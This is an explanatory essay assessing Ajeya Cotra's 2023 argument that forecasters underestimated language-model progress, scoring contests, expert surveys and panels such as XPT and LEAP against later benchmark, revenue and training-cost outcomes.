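# Ajeya Cotra's "Language models surprised us" and the record of forecasts of AI progress

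## What the post argued and how strong its evidence was

People have made forecasts about artificial intelligence for as long as the field has existed, but most were too vague to score. In the past decade, some forecasters have given probabilities for specific questions with set dates, so that others can check later who was right. This matters because companies and governments plan around guesses about what AI will be able to do in two or five years, and their plans will come too late if AI progresses faster than they guessed.

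Ajeya Cotra argued in August 2023 that forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Cotra was then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research among other causes, and had earlier written a long report on when transformative AI might arrive. The argument appeared in *Language models surprised us*, a short post co-drafted with the journalist Kelsey Piper for Planned Obsolescence, the blog they wrote together. A copy on the Effective Altruism Forum is dated 29 August.

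Cotra argued that large language models (programs such as GPT-4, which learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose) had exceeded the expectations of machine-learning researchers, professional forecasters and most other people in 2022 and 2023. She thought more surprises were probably coming and wanted experts to publish their forecasts for 2024 and 2025. The post presents evidence from a forecasting contest, then two surveys, then remarks in interviews, roughly in order from strongest to weakest.

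### The benchmarks, and how to read a forecast

The contest used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with gradable answers that researchers use to compare AI models. MMLU, from September 2020, has multiple-choice exam questions across many school, university and professional subjects. Random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-3 scored 44% when the benchmark came out, and expert level is 89.8%, roughly what a test taker at the 95th percentile gets in each subject. MATH, from early 2021, has free-response problems from high-school mathematics contests, so random guessing scores close to zero. The best model at its launch got about 7%. Its designers said that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as bigger models.

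The difficulty of MATH is somewhat uncertain. Cotra and Piper pointed to computer science undergraduates who had scored between 40% and 90% on a sample of the problems. A reader who downloaded the problems replied that many of them, perhaps most, were plug-and-chug exercises. The students had one hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand, which may account for many of their errors. Strong models now solve nearly all of the problems, so the benchmark is obsolete.

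Forecasters in the contest gave a probability distribution over possible scores, and we can judge each forecast by where the outcome fell in that distribution. If a forecaster put 80% of the probability on scores up to 30%, and the best model then scored exactly 30%, the outcome was at the 80th percentile. An outcome near the 50th percentile means the forecaster's central guess was good. An outcome at the 99th percentile means the forecaster gave a score at least that high about a 1% chance.

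A single surprising outcome can't prove that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, because one-in-a-hundred events do happen. Over many questions, though, a well-calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities match how often things happen, so the outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts. About one in ten should fall outside the 90% interval, which runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, and about half should fall above the median. If forecasters systematically underestimate AI progress, too many outcomes will fall at the high percentiles.

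### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up the contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. His student Dan Hendrycks had led the work on both benchmarks. Open Philanthropy funded the contest, as the post disclosed. Entries stayed open until the end of September, and 60 to 70 people took part. There were six questions, each with a version for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years.

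Two of the six questions were about the computing power that countries and organisations would use. The other four were about the best score any model would have reached on a particular benchmark. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 and an adversarial version of CIFAR-10. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what happens in a short video, and the adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify small images altered to fool it. The first answers came due in June 2022.

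| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (adversarial robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results were far into the upper tail of the forecasts, outside the 90% interval. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on video recognition and somewhat slower on robustness, but both results were within the range the forecasters had thought possible. Cotra reported only the two language results, which is reasonable in a post about language models, and mentioned the other questions in a footnote without giving their results.

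The two misses out of four are probably better treated as one large surprise that shows up twice, because MATH and MMLU aren't independent. The same few language models set the records on both, so one unforeseen improvement in those models moves both scores. If all four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 5% chance of missing two or more (1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³).

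Cotra overstated how much progress the forecasters expected on MMLU. The post describes their forecast as a rise from 44% to 57%, but 44% was GPT-3's score from 2020. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who entered the contest, recorded the best score at the time as 49.8%. The forecasters therefore expected a gain of about 7 points in under a year, and the actual gain was nearly 18.

The MATH figure came from a single paper, on a Google model called Minerva. By Steinhardt's account, the paper came out on the day the question closed, though the post's footnote says it was one day before. Until then, the best published result was about 7%. Had the deadline been a day or so earlier, the forecast of 12.7%, which was the contest's biggest miss, would instead have been slightly too high. The Minerva paper did mention an unpublished result of around 20%, which would have been near the top of the forecasters'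 range if anyone had counted it.

This excuses quite a lot of the error on the 2022 question but very little of the error in the forecast as a whole, because the same forecasters had also predicted 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Minerva roughly reached their 2025 figure in mid-2022. With an earlier deadline, the 2022 forecast would have held up, but Minerva would still have passed the 2023 and 2024 figures ahead of time.

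The MMLU miss has a different weakness as evidence. On some questions, Hypermind's interface capped how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, so the published intervals may be narrower than what they believed. Lifland complained about this at the time, and later gave about a 40% chance that a less restrictive interface would have brought the MMLU result inside the 90% interval of Lifland's own forecast. The cap mattered less for MATH, where Lifland was 90% sure that the result would still have exceeded the 95th percentile.

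Cotra described the forecasters as superforecasters, a term for generalists with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions, but as far as Lifland could tell, anyone could enter. The average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each year's question, which doesn't pay for much research. Steinhardt later wrote that the people he got hadn't seemed especially good at AI questions, or else hadn't tried very hard.

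Steinhardt had an answer to most of these complaints. He had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, for a forecast of MATH performance in 2026. The group was paid a high hourly rate and used a tool that didn't limit how wide its forecast could be. The 50.3% that models reached in June 2022 fell near the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, which means the group saw only about a one-in-four chance that models would do better than that by 2026. I would call this the best single piece of evidence if someone had also asked Samotsvety about 2022.

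 That the result would have sat much deeper in the tail of a 2022 forecast is Steinhardt's inference, though it looks a safe one.

Cotra's claim also covered machine-learning researchers, but the contest provides almost no evidence about them because they had registered no forecasts. Steinhardt had written in 2021 that the crowd's 52% for 2025 surprised him, and that the top of his own range might not have reached 50%. He believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, and some of his students thought much faster. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He concluded from this that the median researcher would have done worse than the Hypermind crowd. He may well be right, but he was relying on his impressions of other people. Cotra and Piper looked for other advance predictions by researchers and found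 none. Steinhardt's own next forecasts, for mid-2023, were close to the actual results.

### Surveys and testimony

To gauge the views of a large group of researchers, Cotra used the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked people with papers at the leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and 352 of them answered. In the summer of 2022, Grace asked a new and larger sample the same questions, worded identically. Only about 6% of this sample had answered before.

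Cotra judged the 2016 forecasts reasonably well calibrated, but noted that games and robotics had progressed more slowly than the experts expected, and language and programming faster. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the milestones one by one and found no overall lean, with six arriving earlier than the median forecast and six later. Individual milestones fit the pattern Cotra described. Models could write Python code for simple algorithms in 2021, five years ahead of the forecast, while the forecast dates for StarCraft, Angry Birds and laundry all passed without a machine meeting the milestone.

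The 2022 answers look far worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the experts' median and none came later. For eight of the nine, the experts had given less than a 10% chance of it happening so early. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey ended, and the judges who graded the milestones thought it met five of them at once. The experts had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

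Alexander's doubts about what these answers measure weaken the survey as evidence for Cotra. Some of the milestones had already happened when Grace sent out the questions. In 2022 the experts expected a program to beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2027, though one had done so in 2019, and expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2025, though it had done so in 2021. The order in which they expected the milestones had almost no relation to the actual order (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2). The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061, but for the automation of every occupation it was 2138.

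Alexander suspected that many respondents just picked a number of years that sounded about right, such as a few for a task that seemed easy, five or ten for a medium one, and fifty for a hard one. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years, halfway between what we would see if experts kept to their dates and if they always gave the same number of years from now. If he was right, the good score in 2016 was partly luck, and the bad one in 2022 came largely from people who hadn't followed language models closely. Cotra's narrow claim still holds, since these people were certainly surprised. But the survey is much weaker evidence that experts who study the question carefully still underestimate the pace of progress.

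The testimony is even weaker evidence. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist long known for expecting slow progress, told an interviewer that he had thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years off, and that the acceleration had caught him completely off guard. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a Senate committee that the leap to systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. Academics had told Cotra the same in private, particularly about GPT-4's programming and reasoning. They were all recalling their expectations after the event, with no numbers to check, and researchers who weren't surprised had less reason to say so.

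### The call for forecasts and the billion-dollar run

At the end of the post, Cotra asked researchers to register forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do in the real world as well as on benchmarks, arguing that badly underestimating near-term progress could be very risky. One reader asked how anyone would do this, given how poorly people understand many of these abilities. ESPAI shows the difficulty, since a panel of judges had to decide whether AI had reached milestones such as writing a good history essay.

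The second part was a forecast of the cost of training, the computation that produces a model. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions and tried to change each other's minds. Both groups' final median forecasts for the most expensive training run of 2030 were roughly $100 million to $180 million. Cotra found this baffling and predicted that the most expensive run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

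Readers of the forum copy went through the tournament's report and found that the experts had started out much higher than the superforecasters and came down after discussion, while the superforecasters moved up only a little. Discussion therefore moved the experts' better forecast towards the superforecasters' worse one. One reader suspected groupthink among the superforecasters. Dropouts may also have contributed, because 51% of the experts left the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

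Scoring the two forecasts depends on what "cost" means. The research group Epoch AI counts the hardware's loss of value during the training run, plus the energy. It estimates on this basis that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train, and it gets the same figure from the rental price of the chips. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run to date in Epoch AI's database. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

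On that definition, Cotra's forecast was too high by a factor of about two. Judging by Grok 4 alone, the XPT medians for 2030 were already too low by a factor of 2.7 to 4.9 in 2025. They could prove accurate only if the most expensive run of 2030 cost a fraction of what xAI spent in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, Cotra's error equals a little over six months of growth. The exact numbers are uncertain because the Grok 4 estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI and the database covers only some models. There may also have been an undisclosed billion-dollar run.

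Cotra's forecast looks better if training is defined to include more than the final run. Denain and Wu explain that the final run comes after experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data and the training of models that are never released. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's. But that money paid for a year's work on many models, and Cotra's forecast was about the largest single run. Spending did grow rapidly, as Cotra expected, though much of it went into experiments.

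Others who were closer to AI development made the same mistake on a larger scale. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected training runs to cost close to a billion dollars in 2024 and up to ten billion within the following two years. Epoch projected that year that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and the estimates so far are consistent with that projection.

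## The case that forecasters keep underestimating AI

Cotra predicted more surprises after 2023, and people who think forecasters underestimate AI progress now have much more evidence than Cotra had. Many of the XPT's questions have resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute has set up a panel that makes new forecasts every month, and AI Impacts has repeated its survey of researchers. The largest errors by far are in forecasts about mathematics.

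### The XPT's questions about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests. One used MATH and another used MMLU, as Steinhardt's contest had. A third used QuALITY, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. For the fourth, participants estimated when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI systems did so in July 2025.

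The figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They are the probabilities each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
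| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The benchmark figures make most sense as the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, since forecasters would put little probability on any exact score. On that reading, superforecasters gave about a one-in-eleven chance that models would do as well on MATH as they actually did. The last row is the simple average of each group's four figures, 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

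Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on this measure. All eight figures are below that. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in a thousand tries (0.389⁴ ÷ 24), and 24.6% or less about four times in a hundred (0.985⁴ ÷ 24). They aren't independent, since progress in the same few language models drives all four, so luck is a more plausible explanation than those odds suggest. It's still a poor explanation for the superforecasters' results, but a more plausible one for the experts', who barely missed on QuALITY.

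The dates make the result more damaging. The tournament ended about four months after the Minerva paper, so participants had time to learn from it. They still expected too little on the same two benchmarks. (Across the tournament as a whole the two groups were about equally accurate, and both expected too much of climate technology.)

### A panel that had seen the surprises

The institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI company employees. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. These superforecasters have better credentials than Steinhardt's entrants did, since they either finished in the top 2% of a large US government forecasting tournament or hold a certificate from Good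 Judgment Inc, a company that runs open tournaments. All of them had watched three years of fast progress before making their first LEAP forecast.

One of LEAP's early questions used FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The benchmark has an original set, Tiers 1–3, and a harder Tier 4 that Epoch added in July 2025. Only 23% of LEAP's experts and 6% of the public expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

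The best score rose from 40.7% at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*) to 94% by September 2026 (Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). That same month, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4, where the best score at launch had been about 5%, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Three-quarters of the experts had expected this to take more than five years, but it took about one.

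LEAP's other big mathematics question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians have solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, without AI. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving one of the other six (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed a lot about 2040, with a quarter of them saying 81% or more and another quarter saying 30% or less.

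About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed in November.

The resolution rules make the panel's forecasts harder to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. Recognition requires publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. If AI only assisted, five specialists also have to agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. For a solution to count by the end of 2027,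 someone would have had to publish it by the end of 2025. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve "no", and a forecast of 10% will earn a good score.

Anyone who had read the rule should have given a probability close to zero, as the superforecaster Dan Mayland did with 2%. The experts' median of 10% suggests that many of them ignored the rule and guessed when AI would solve a problem. If so, they gave a 10% chance to something that happened more than a year before the deadline. The 2030 forecast could also look more accurate than it should, because the Clay Institute can be slow to recognise a proof. It took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

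Mayland, who works on LEAP, gave 40% for 2030, twice the median of either group, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that AI might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and was surprised that the rest of the panel seemed to give it so little weight. Hassabis was off by only a few months, though OpenAI solved one first.

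Forecasters elsewhere weren't much bolder. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has stricter terms, since the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result. The median forecast was December 2035, and the group gave about a one-in-four chance of a solution before 2030, though it had only 17 forecasters, too few to put much weight on.

### Three hours, eight months early

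LEAP's forecasters also underestimated AI progress in software, but by less. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds at 80% of the software tasks that would take a human expert three hours. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

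On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes this as already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions, with more than seven months left. The model had beaten the public's median forecast and covered over 80% of the rise that the median expert expected by December. The panel's forecasts for the level weren't bad, but it overestimated how long AI would take to get there.

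By then, the superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, earlier than the experts (2030) and the public (2037). This reversed the pattern in the XPT, where superforecasters had given each of the four AI outcomes a lower probability than experts had.

Both groups have also raised their forecasts. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's members rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Unbiased forecasters should revise down about as often as up, so a long run of upward revisions would suggest that forecasters keep starting too low. But this comparison covers only two surveys, nine months apart, and only slightly more participants moved up by more than a level (about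 15%) than down by more than a level (11%).

### The researchers who said 2054

In December 2024 AI Impacts ran ESPAI again, surveying more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey.

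This comparison depends on what the researchers were forecasting. In the 2023 edition, the task was to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems and "solve one without more input from humans". The list could include the Millennium problems or less famous ones. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents to call a task feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Grace, in *FAQ*, describes the other editions as very similar to the 2023 one, so the wording in the 2024 edition was probably close to this.

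This is easier than LEAP's question in two ways, because lesser problems count and a lab only has to be within a year of success. But AI also has to work without further human help, so a proof in which it only assisted wouldn't qualify. Because of that condition, one could dispute whether the milestone was reached in 2026. It would be much harder to argue that the researchers were right to expect another three decades, given how much else AI has done in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its then unreleased Astra model, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, said that such models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds more important open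 problems.

The survey method may also have made the date somewhat later. Half of ESPAI's respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. The others give the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers consistently imply later dates. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. On the 2023 question about machines that outperform humans at every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. The combined forecast was 24 years. If the mathematics forecast were late to the same degree, correcting it would move the date from 2054 only to the mid-2040s.

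The survey can't show that people who study AI forecasting would have said the same. In 2023 each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks, and the questionnaire took about 16 minutes. Alexander suspects that many researchers pick a number of years that sounds right for a very hard task, which would explain an answer of about thirty years quite well. It would also explain why the date hardly changed. In 2023 the researchers put the same milestone 27 years away, at about 2050, so the later survey seems to have pushed it back by four years. By contrast, their date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, from 2060 to 2047.

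### Todd's scorecard

Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Critics accused the article of repeating company hype. In October 2026 Todd scored it, along with forecasts by several other groups, and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months.

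Todd ranks superforecasters and the general public as the least accurate forecasters of AI progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies came closest, and they were mostly the only ones to expect too much. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
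| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
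| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The size of the errors varies widely. Revenue reached the superforecasters' figure about five months early, while FrontierMath scores came close to Todd's forecast for 2030 more than three years early. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so the typical forecaster missed by more. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three had outcomes that fell inside the stated range or were on course to, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of success on the Millennium problems by December 2027, which was lower than the LEAP experts' median.

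Even some very aggressive forecasts were too low in places. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast AI progress, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year that month. The scenario was still too fast overall, at least on measurable trends. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later put the figure at about 75%.

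The praise for company leaders is somewhat too generous. If they predict something within six months and it takes 18, they are off by a factor of three, which is more than "a little". Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and it didn't. Leaders also make many imprecise public statements, so anyone looking back can find some that turned out right. The panel members, by contrast, had to give numerical answers to fixed questions.

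Todd also chose which questions to include after seeing how they turned out. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the LEAP questions beforehand, so Todd couldn't shape them to fit the argument, but two of the five rows in the table are benchmarks on which models improved unusually fast. Todd does report counterexamples. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Todd's median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

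## The case that the error is limited to some questions and some forecasters

Forecasters don't always expect too little from AI, so raising a forecast doesn't always improve it. A group of people who already expected fast progress got several of 2025's benchmark scores about right, and raising those forecasts would have made them worse. On questions other than benchmarks, forecasters have often expected too much.

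### People who expected fast progress

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts 421 respondents, including Cotra. Five of the questions were about the best score on benchmarks relevant to automating AI research.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
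| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real Python software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code that a model starts with, and 1 matches what human experts achieved. Two of the starting scores jump because OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, while the survey was open.

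The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench result may be a little low, because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other models of the time might have done better. Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each answer. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of those intervals contained the result, so the intervals were well calibrated overall. Fewer than two in five answers came with an interval, though, and the respondents who gave them may have been more careful than the rest.

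The respondents weren't typical forecasters. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, 17 years sooner than the researchers in the 2023 ESPAI. Three-quarters of the respondents also thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

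Even this group badly underestimated revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained it. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

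But they overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Their forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings were mixed. They thought OpenAI would probably raise its ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy, and it did, but they gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which it also did.

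### A scenario of very fast progress

*AI 2027* gives dates for many of its events, so its authors could check how closely reality had followed the schedule. For each numerical prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace multiplier, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI took until October. Two to three months of growth in the scenario took about six in reality, giving a multiplier of 0.44, according to a comment by one of the scenario's authors on the blog Second Thoughts.

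The headline figure of 65% depends on how these multipliers are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought computing power mattered less than what models could do with it, so they averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Without that grouping, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their choice is defensible, but it accounts for a good part of the apparent delay.

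Another part comes from a mistake about the starting point. The scenario scored poorly on how much AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. One author explained in a comment for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, that they had set their estimate for early 2025 too high. AI reached roughly that level by late 2025. The miss on SWE-bench Verified is more straightforward, since the scenario had models at 85% by mid-2025 and the best one reached 74.5%.

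Lifland and Kokotajlo revised the figure to 75% in July 2026. The next full grading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), put the pace at 70–90% in August. Some of that rise may come from a change in which predictions were graded, because the AI Futures Project had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified. By then the largest error was in predicting public attention to AI, which doesn't measure how fast AI improves.

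In November, *AI 2027* began to look too slow on the measure that matters most to its plot, how much AI speeds up AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The estimate covers one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Still, *AI 2027* is a much weaker example of overestimation than it was in February.

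The same forecasters have also erred in both directions. During 2025 they moved their dates for full coding automation later. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier, Kokotajlo's by more than a year, because coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected.

### Questions about other things

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from the forecasting platform Metaculus, with prize money and 111 questions. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved. The analysis Open Philanthropy (2023) published found no overall bias, since the results were spread evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts. But forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of machine-learning papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators,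 such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that difference.

This is the best evidence that underestimation is specific to benchmarks, because the organisers fixed the questions in advance and didn't choose them to make a point. But some of the questions had little to do with AI progress. Several concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the answers to questions about the number of papers in a six-month period depended heavily on conference deadlines. Pandemic shortages and cryptocurrency miners had also temporarily driven up the price of graphics chips, which made computing power look disappointing. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

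The forecasts weren't very good either. About 70% of them beat a forecast that treated every outcome in the range as equally likely. Their average score was 0.70, against 2.17 for comparable questions across the site. When forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic, and the result fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th. The forecasts showed no bias overall because large errors in both directions roughly cancelled out.

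The XPT's participants underestimated progress in AI but greatly overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply too cautious about new technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

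Across the resolved questions, individual participants also failed to beat the simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. Both methods did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts helped a lot, but even the medians didn't beat trend extrapolation. Assuming no change works on most subjects, but it would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks.

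### The speed-up that experts expected

Experts overestimated AI in a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers described each task and estimated how long it would take before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

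| | Effect of AI on time per task |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast by economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' own forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The programmers still believed that AI had saved them time after it had slowed them down. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so chance probably can't explain the gap between the forecasts and the result. The setting may explain much of it. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, the programmers already knew them very well, and only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. Earlier experiments with simpler, artificial tasks had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%, and the experts' forecasts fall between the two.

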